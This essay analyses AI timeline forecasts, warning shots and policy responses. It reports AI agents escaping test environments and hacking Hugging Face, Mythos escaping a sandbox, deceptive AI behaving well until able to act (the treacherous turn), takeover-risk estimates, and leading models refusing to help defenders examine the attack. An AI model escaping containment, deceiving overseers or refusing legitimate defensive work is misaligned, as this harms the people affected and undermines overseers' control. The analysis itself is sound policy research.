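If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their ideas. If computing power grows in the same proportion as productivity, it would account for 45% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. The distinction between AI and computing power matters for a forecast even if AI also caused the extra spending, because a company can copy an AI researcher far more easily than it can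 double its supply of chips every few months.

### One report or several?

Christiano's forecasts have also changed a great deal. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, or about 1.6% a year if spread evenly. In November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Moving from 1.6% to one in three takes a likelihood ratio of about 30. That equals about five successive updates of the size he had planned for an olympiad gold, and the new forecast is for something more powerful. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Together, these figures imply that if such an AI exists within a year, it has about a 30% chance of taking over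 in that time.

Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, but he hasn't withdrawn his criticism of present models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. He also still thinks it naive to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

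One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that he saw nothing like this. His experience is good evidence of how much AI helps in his own job, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers use stronger unreleased models and far more computing power. Erdil's doubts are more relevant, though he is less sceptical than his date of 2040 suggests. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's estimate from 20% to 50%, so the two disagree less than experts and superforecasters did in 2022.

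Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their minds in November were correcting an earlier mistake. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Todd had also written in May that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to speed up progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

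This is Carlsmith's complaint about predictable updates. It applies to anyone who already believed the companies, but people who distrusted them had good reason to wait for METR. Mowshowitz also sees overreaction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default outcome.

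When many forecasters shorten their timelines at once, readers may count each revision as new evidence. Suppose a reader moves from 10% to 25% because of METR's report, a likelihood ratio of 3. If they then treat three forecasters' reactions to the report as three more pieces of evidence of the same strength, they will reach 90%. If all three forecasters were only repeating METR's finding, the reader should have stayed at 25%.

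The forecasters were clearly not independent of one another. Mowshowitz presents both the AI Futures Project's new dates and Christiano's as responses to METR. Cotra works at METR, though she took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. Tadepalli's criticism uses a model of Greenblatt's. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview. He wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview added "further fuel", partly because of Christiano's standing in the field.

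The forecasters did more than repeat METR's findings. A forecaster who reads a report critically and accepts it provides some evidence that it has no obvious flaw, and Tadepalli's post shows that readers were looking for flaws. Christiano, who spoke as a private citizen, had recently joined OpenAI's board and may know things that METR does not. His forecast could therefore add new evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from OpenAI and how much from METR's report. A similar assessment at OpenAI or Google, by people who hadn't worked on METR's, would be stronger evidence than another dozen forecasts based on Anthropic's data.

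## Policies that wait for warning signs

Forecasters can change their predicted dates within days of a report like METR's, but governments need months or years to pass a law, and most have wanted clear evidence of danger first. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that most governments have balked at mandatory safeguards for advanced AI. They also report that some security experts say only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would change this.

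Waiting has real advantages. Strict rules are expensive, early ones may aim at the wrong problem, and the evidence about AI improves every year. But a policy of waiting protects people only if four things are true:

1. A warning sign will come before serious harm.
2. People will notice it.
3. They will agree on what it means.
4. They will act on it in time.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. So a person can find every step plausible and still have more reason to doubt the conclusion than to believe it. This doesn't refute the argument, because acting early can also go wrong.

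### A sign before the harm

Small accidents are usually far more common than large ones, so the first serious AI accident will probably not be the worst. This is the best reason to expect a warning shot, an incident or result that shows a danger before the worst harm occurs.

The LEAP panel's forecasts give the first premise some support. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% to 18% by that year. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European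 Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the chance of a major harm by roughly the same time, though holding back one model is a much smaller step than passing a lasting law.

The argument about small accidents does not cover an AI that conceals its aims. Such a system would have good reason to behave well until it could achieve them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Years without an incident would then be about as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one, so they would be weak evidence of safety. The first premise is fairly strong for accidents and for criminals' use of AI, but weak for deliberate deception by the AI.

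### Signs that people missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not at first notice the attack, which lasted days.

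*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay from early August, recounts that Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar, less serious incidents. The signs had existed for some time, but nobody at Anthropic recognised them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Meta disclosed another incident on 6 August.

The essay also lists public warning signs that it says almost everyone ignored. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks. The news reached front pages, and Congress held one hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, but interest had faded by the new year. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The attack drew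 little reaction abroad. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment.

The essay plausibly suggests that July's break-in attracted attention partly because the companies themselves said it mattered. But the list of earlier events makes the earlier neglect look worse than it was. Kahn and Forlini report that Mythos's hacking ability alarmed American security officials and financial regulators in April and began to change federal policy, so officials had noticed the model even if they overlooked its escape. Hindsight also exaggerates the neglect, because anyone who knows about July can pick out the earlier events that resemble it.

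### How the unusual becomes normal

People may also stop noticing a sign because they have seen it too often. Some of the best evidence for this comes from research on weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, searched 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 for words about the weather. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

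People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. The effect wore off with repetition, and people no longer remarked on unusual cold where it had returned for more than five years in a row. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

People had stopped talking about extreme temperatures but had not adapted to them. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure. Using climate projections with high emissions, they then estimated that Americans who judged temperatures by their recent experience would find about a quarter of years cooler than normal, even as the country warmed steadily through the century.

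The result does not carry over directly to AI, because AI changes much faster than the climate. If the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, this year is only 0.2°C warmer than a baseline four years old, and ordinary variation easily hides that difference. Even on METR's slowest trend, AI time horizons have doubled every 196 days, so they become about 175 times longer in four years. A person whose idea of normal AI is four years out of date should find today's systems astonishing. Habituation could still matter if people get used to AI much faster than to weather, or if they notice only that each month's model is slightly better than the last. Polls don't settle this, since overall American concern has been flat since 2023 while young adults have grown more worried.

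Moore and colleagues also warn that their findings concern average temperatures, and that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to. A break-in is more like a storm than a warm week. But people can notice an extreme event without drawing a wider conclusion from it. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed answers from 1,605 people who compared 2022 with earlier years. Those who had experienced more record-hot days were more likely to say daytime heat had worsened, but the record days had no detectable effect on whether they believed in climate change.

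### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the third premise, that people will agree on what a sign means. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. When all three people in the room were real students, only three of eight groups reacted. If the students had behaved as they did alone, at least one person would have reacted in 98% of groups.

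Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and they all see calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. He thinks an alarm gets people to leave anyway because it creates common knowledge: everybody knows that everybody has heard it, so nobody will look foolish by leaving.

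"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that AI will only ever give ambiguous warning signs. People at the front of a field often fail to see a breakthrough coming, even their own. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Researchers who say AI is far off often point out how hard their work is, but frontier work will feel hard right up until the breakthrough.

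He also thought people could always explain an achievement by saying the task was easier than it had looked, and that they would often be right. The first impressive tasks that machines master, such as chess, tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

At a conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested that no robot would be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out view of the next few years.

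A fire alarm in his sense differs from a warning shot. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning olympiad gold, if people had widely agreed beforehand that general reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement before the 2025 gold medal, so it did not serve as a fire alarm. Even after AI began to solve famous problems, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while the LEAP panel's median forecast from that spring for when AGI would be generally recognized was 2050.

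Yudkowsky was right that the disagreement would last, but his explanation for it now looks weaker. If fear of embarrassment kept people quiet, Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, would probably not have said publicly that superintelligence might arrive within a year. Yudkowsky allowed that such talk might become acceptable very shortly before the end. That exception protects his theory but makes it harder to test, because both silence and open alarm now fit it.

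Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a British Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few people who risk looking silly early, and that embarrassment slows this growth without stopping it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested instead that alarms work, when they do, because schools drill children to obey them.

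A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of Grace's reply posted to the forum LessWrong, thought she had proved the wrong point. Natural alarms may be rare for most risks, but the commenter saw that as the problem, because somebody has to pay to build a way of creating common knowledge and nobody has done so for AI. Both can be right. Grace's account, in which concern builds gradually, fits Washington in 2026 quite well, since several events added up there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation in isolation, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. The commenter's point bears on the separate question of whether gradual concern is fast enough. One way to build an alarm is to agree in advance on a threshold for action.

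### One break-in, several lessons

People disagreed even about whether the July incident was new. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known case of an AI system designing and carrying out such an attack by itself. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* replied, in effect, that a security company had reported an automated attacker three weeks earlier. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and still didn't know how to prevent it. Anyone who really had expected it should have changed their beliefs very little, but the incident might still have made it easier for them to win support for a law, because other people now knew such attacks were possible.

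The dispute over cause matters more for policy. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for developers, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident was clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build powerful agents safely. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than on how managers designed and ran the tests may end up building OpenAI's defence for it.

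*We have been warned* asks whether OpenAI was careless or whether containing such models is fundamentally hard, and finds neither answer comforting. We can't tell from the break-in alone which explanation is right, because it was likely under both. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are more useful, because carelessness at OpenAI alone would have given no particular reason to expect similar failures elsewhere. They suggest that several companies share either the difficulty or the carelessness.

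The same facts also led people to opposite conclusions about what governments should do. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused to examine the attack. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and said they would then owe the public a defence against attacks. More detail about the break-in would not settle their disagreement.

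Five weeks later, on 26 August, METR published an independent investigation. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarised its main finding: about 700 agents had taken part over six days, not one or two as people had believed. Misbehaviour by one agent might be a fluke, and misbehaviour by 700 suggests a tendency, but these agents exchanged messages and influenced one another, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. Someone who had settled on a view in July now had reason to reconsider it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

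### Why some disasters change the law

Governments act after some shocks and ignore others. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a government changes course when officials accept that there is a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours it, all at the same time. This opportunity, which Kingdon called a policy window, usually closes quickly, so advocates succeed by having a proposal waiting.

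Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines shocks that political scientists call focusing events. Such an event is sudden and rare, and it does harm or raises the possibility of worse harm. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time, so officials can't manage the news as they can with a slow trend. Birkland found that an event's effect depends largely on whether an organised group is ready to use it.

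The wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in March 1989 met all of these conditions. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the wreck. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. The shooting drew at least as much public attention, and a popular proposal for wider background checks on gun buyers was ready. Even with that attention, the proposal could not get enough votes, and it failed in the Senate four months later.

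By this account, the Hugging Face break-in was a moderately good focusing event. It was sudden and easy to describe, and it suggested that worse could follow. However, its direct victim was a technology company, and few voters lost anything.

### What the break-in caused

Many things happened in the months after July. One counts as an effect of the break-in only if it would not otherwise have happened at about the same time and in about the same form.

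Without the incident, METR would have had nothing to investigate and OpenAI would have had nothing to call a "warning shot." Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, noted that the company's report of 26 August described the incident as a "warning shot" to itself and the world. Journalists had used the phrase since July, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) pointed out that Sam Altman was in Washington that same week to press for a quick release of the company's latest model. A company gives up little by calling something a warning, so the phrase does not show how much OpenAI's leaders changed their minds.

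The break-in also led directly to official inquiries. On 3 August, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Nguyen and colleagues list later inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. California went furthest, suing on 16 November and alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California could not have made that claim without the break-in, but some states already had other complaints against OpenAI. Marcus mentions in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Florida was suing it over risks to children.

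The effect on public opinion is much less clear, because Pew's series stops in June and the AP-NORC poll from October has no earlier round for comparison. Gallup asked about the country's most important problem both before and after the incident, and the share naming technology may have risen slightly afterwards. But if the true share had stayed at 0.4%, samples of about 1,000 people would produce two consecutive readings of 1% roughly one time in seven. Any effect was probably small, at least on what people consider the top priority.

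Federal policy had started to change before July. Kahn and Forlini describe an executive order in early June that set up a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and invited companies to submit models before release. On 12 June, after Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to switch off both models for all users for two weeks. In the week before OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a body through which AI companies would regulate themselves.

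Because of these earlier steps, it is hard to attribute the White House accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, to the break-in. Some voluntary scheme was likely anyway, though the break-in may have affected its content. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments could be a response to the break-in, which began inside a company's own tests, but they could also reflect a general distrust of AI companies.

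The same doubt applies to the bills before Congress. After the break-in, Newstex's *From simulation to reality* reported that two House members, one from each party, had introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that by early December there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, each with a new regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which closely matches the Hugging Face case. The break-in probably influenced that provision. But Mythos, the summer's mathematics results and the Democrats' victory in the November elections also gave legislators reasons to act, and no bill had become law.

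One precaution may not have been a response to the break-in. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't verify his motives, and the company had found three incidents of its own that summer, but his statement suggests that companies sometimes act without a public shock. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

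Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until about July 2028 to comply. That is too late if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, but early enough if the LEAP panel is right about 2050. People often favour waiting because they are unsure about timelines, yet the fourth premise is true only if timelines are long or the government acts unusually quickly.

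### Two ways to be wrong

Acting on a misleading sign can also do harm. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and then stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in about one recipient in 100,000. The decision may have been reasonable given the evidence that spring, but it gave people a reason to doubt later warnings.

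Three Mile Island, which some AI experts chose as a comparison, is also an ambiguous model. The 1979 reactor accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on public health. It led to better training and supervision, but it also hardened opposition to nuclear power, which produces far less air pollution than the coal it could have replaced. Like the break-in, the accident was only partly responsible for what followed, since American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before it happened.

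Restrictions on AI could keep useful tools from people who need them. Hugging Face's trouble with models that refused defensive work is a small example. The June export controls are harder to judge because Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the government lifted the controls, but every customer lost access in the meantime.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is the best choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is on course to cause a disaster that restrictions would prevent. If so, a warning sign will appear in time with 60% probability. If not, a similar but misleading sign will appear with 20% probability. The three possible policies then lead to these mistakes:

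| Policy | Chance of restricting needlessly | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 90% | 0% |
| Wait for a sign, then restrict | 18% | 4% |
| Never restrict | 0% | 10% |

On these figures, waiting is best if missing a real danger is between 3 and 18 times as bad as restricting needlessly. The government should never restrict if the ratio is below 3, and should restrict at once if it is above 18. People who think the worst outcome is human extinction will put the ratio far above 18, so more evidence about warning signs would not persuade many of them to wait.

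The range also depends on how quickly the government responds. If it responded in time to only half of the real signs, the chance of missing a real danger would rise from 4% to 7%, and waiting would be best only for ratios between 6 and about 10. Missed signs and long arguments about their meaning also narrow the range. Supporters of waiting therefore have a strong reason to back measures that make it work, such as drafting laws in advance and the mandatory reporting of security incidents that Representative Greg Casar of Texas demanded after the break-in.

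## Stating in advance what would change one's mind

Before seeing a piece of evidence, people can write down how it would change their beliefs. This doesn't guarantee an honest update. Tetlock's experts changed their beliefs less than their own written figures implied they should, but this could be shown only because they had recorded those figures in advance.

### Looking for questions that would move both sides

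In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.1%. The 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well, began with a median of 25%. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance what evidence should change each side's mind.

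Discussion changed the two sides' estimates little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and the final median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that side used. Among other scholars who have worked with an opponent, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

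The organisers and participants also collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each one, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and the estimate of catastrophe they would then hold. The organisers calculated the estimate after a "no", since the two must average out to the present one. These are some of the median answers (the organisers took each median separately, so the rows don't balance exactly):

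| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
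| AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants trust their peers to notice important new evidence. Relying on peers is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group does it, the group has the same problem as the students in the smoke-filled room, who each waited for someone else to look worried.

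The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. A sceptic whom the report calls Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael would move to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap. If it doesn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find them, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Using a compromise figure of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only about 5% smaller than at the start. Most of that convergence would come from Yael lowering the estimate because METR hadn't found the abilities.

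A question can settle a dispute only if people disagree about the answer but agree about what it would mean. If Blake and Yael had both thought catastrophe likely after a "yes" and very unlikely after a "no", the answer would have closed most of the gap between their estimates. The sceptics' estimates were also low, which limited how much they could consistently expect to change them. Several cruxes together might explain more than 5% of the gap, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

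Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030, so a question that closes in 2030 could do little to settle it. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

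### Did participants move as they had said?

Nobody can fully answer this yet, because most of the questions stay open until 2030 and the Forecasting Research Institute's forum posts up to November 2025 include no follow-up survey of the 22 participants.

The Riemann proof of November 2026 appears to answer the mathematics question "yes", although researchers at Open Philanthropy will make the final decision. A solution to any unsolved Millennium Prize Problem counts if AI supplied the key pieces. In 2023 neither group expected the answer to change their views much. The typical sceptic expected almost no change in their estimate, and the typical concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried after a "yes" than after a "no". A participant who was badly frightened by the proof would therefore be contradicting a forecast made in 2023. But that forecast was made in ten minutes, and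 nobody knew then that AI would solve hundreds of other open problems in the same months.

Another question is whether an AI will forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 19% chance and expected to double their estimate of 0.1% if it happened. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

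The July 2026 break-in shows how a question's wording can make it hard to resolve. One question asks whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, and it lists hacking as a form of power-seeking. OpenAI's agents certainly hacked, but it is unclear whether stopping a test counts as trying to disable the system. The concerned group had given this question a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%, so a ruling would help show which group forecast better.

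Some evidence from 2023 suggests that people don't know in advance what will change their minds. The median concerned participant expected the risk to be 20% if the United States adopted at least four policies from a list of twelve, and 22.9% if it didn't. Yet of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three gave the response of governments or the public as a reason, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%. The comparison isn't exact, because public alarm that spring was broader than the listed policies.

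Small changes in procedure also changed the answers. The organisers asked twice how likely a catastrophe would be after two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% when they had ten minutes and 17% when they had about an hour. The 17% estimate was lower than the one they gave for a future without the disasters. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, presumably because some participants thought the disasters would frighten governments into acting, while others took them as a sign that nobody was in control.

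### Building a conditional tree

The institute also tested a more systematic way of finding informative questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviews went as follows:

1. The interviewee estimates the probability of a final outcome, in this case that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
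2. She suggests events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that have at least a 10% chance, and that would change her estimate a lot.
3. She picks the best one and gives her new estimate, supposing that it has happened.
4. She does the same for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, each time supposing that the earlier events have happened.

The researchers then turned each event into a precise question and asked other forecasters to score it. The score, called the value of information, measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If the answer moves her from probability p to probability q, she gains

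information = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much better she should expect her forecast to score on a standard logarithmic measure of accuracy if q is right and she uses it instead of p. The question's value is the average of her gains from a "yes" and a "no", weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

Suppose her estimate of catastrophe is 10%, and she sees a 20% chance of a warning sign that would raise it to 30%. Without the sign, her estimate must fall to 5%. The gain is 0.222 bits from a "yes" and 0.024 from a "no", so the question is worth 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or about 0.064 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.469 bits, so the question provides about 14% of the most she could learn. Two other questions show why both the size and the likelihood of an update matter:

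| Event | Chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely warning sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Unlikely disaster | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Likely event that means little | 80% | 11% | 6% | 0.8% |

Eight superforecasters scored a selection of the new questions and ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is an easy standard to beat, because people often forecast a popular question for its own sake rather than as a clue to something else. The best popular question provided 0.28% of the maximum and the best new one 6.3%. Experts and superforecasters again differed on which questions were informative. Whether the world would still lack an AGI with reliably safe aims in 2070 was worth 14.7% of the maximum to the experts and 0.4% to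 the superforecasters.

### Why conditional forecasts are hard to judge

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. Even if it does, most people who make forecasts about 2100 will die before anyone can check the outcome. Meanwhile, researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, and at first they often weren't. For example, a forecaster who gives a warning sign a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 60% chance if the sign appears, should put the total risk of catastrophe at 12% or higher, so a total of 10% would be a mistake.

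A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether the forecaster thinks the condition would cause the outcome. Someone might reasonably expect a higher risk of catastrophe if Congress passes a strict AI law, even if the law itself would make people safer, because Congress would probably pass one only after something alarming happened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore can't say whether participants thought a given policy would help. Alexander describes a test of causal judgment that the institute is developing with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

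Even coherent answers may miss the real disagreement. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that people think about a problem in different terms, so a list of events that suits one person may leave out what matters to another. It suggests that a reader borrow the structure of someone else's reasoning and fill in her own probabilities, which would show where she and the other person disagree.

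### If-then commitments

A company can state in advance what it will do, as well as what it will believe. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers promise specific protections once a model reaches a specific ability, and delay the model if the protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep users from easily getting that help. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he had an interest in the idea's success.

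People who disagree about the risk can still agree to strengthen protections if an AI gains a dangerous ability. Someone who thinks that ability is decades away can readily sign, because he expects never to have to act on the commitment. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protections become necessary.

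A threshold has the same weakness as a forecast, since the person who set it may later find a reason why it didn't count. The incentive to do so is much stronger with a threshold, because a company that keeps its promise may lose months to a rival.

### Three decisions under pressure

OpenAI's first framework tracked four dangers, including persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion in 2024 and removed the category in April 2025. It said the framework should cover only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would deal with persuasion by banning political campaigning and investigating misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the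 change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

OpenAI's distinction is reasonable, since propaganda usually does its damage gradually and people can respond. However, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had named AI influence on an election as one of the few events that would greatly raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They meant influence by an AI acting on its own, but a company that no longer tracks persuasion is less likely to anticipate this.

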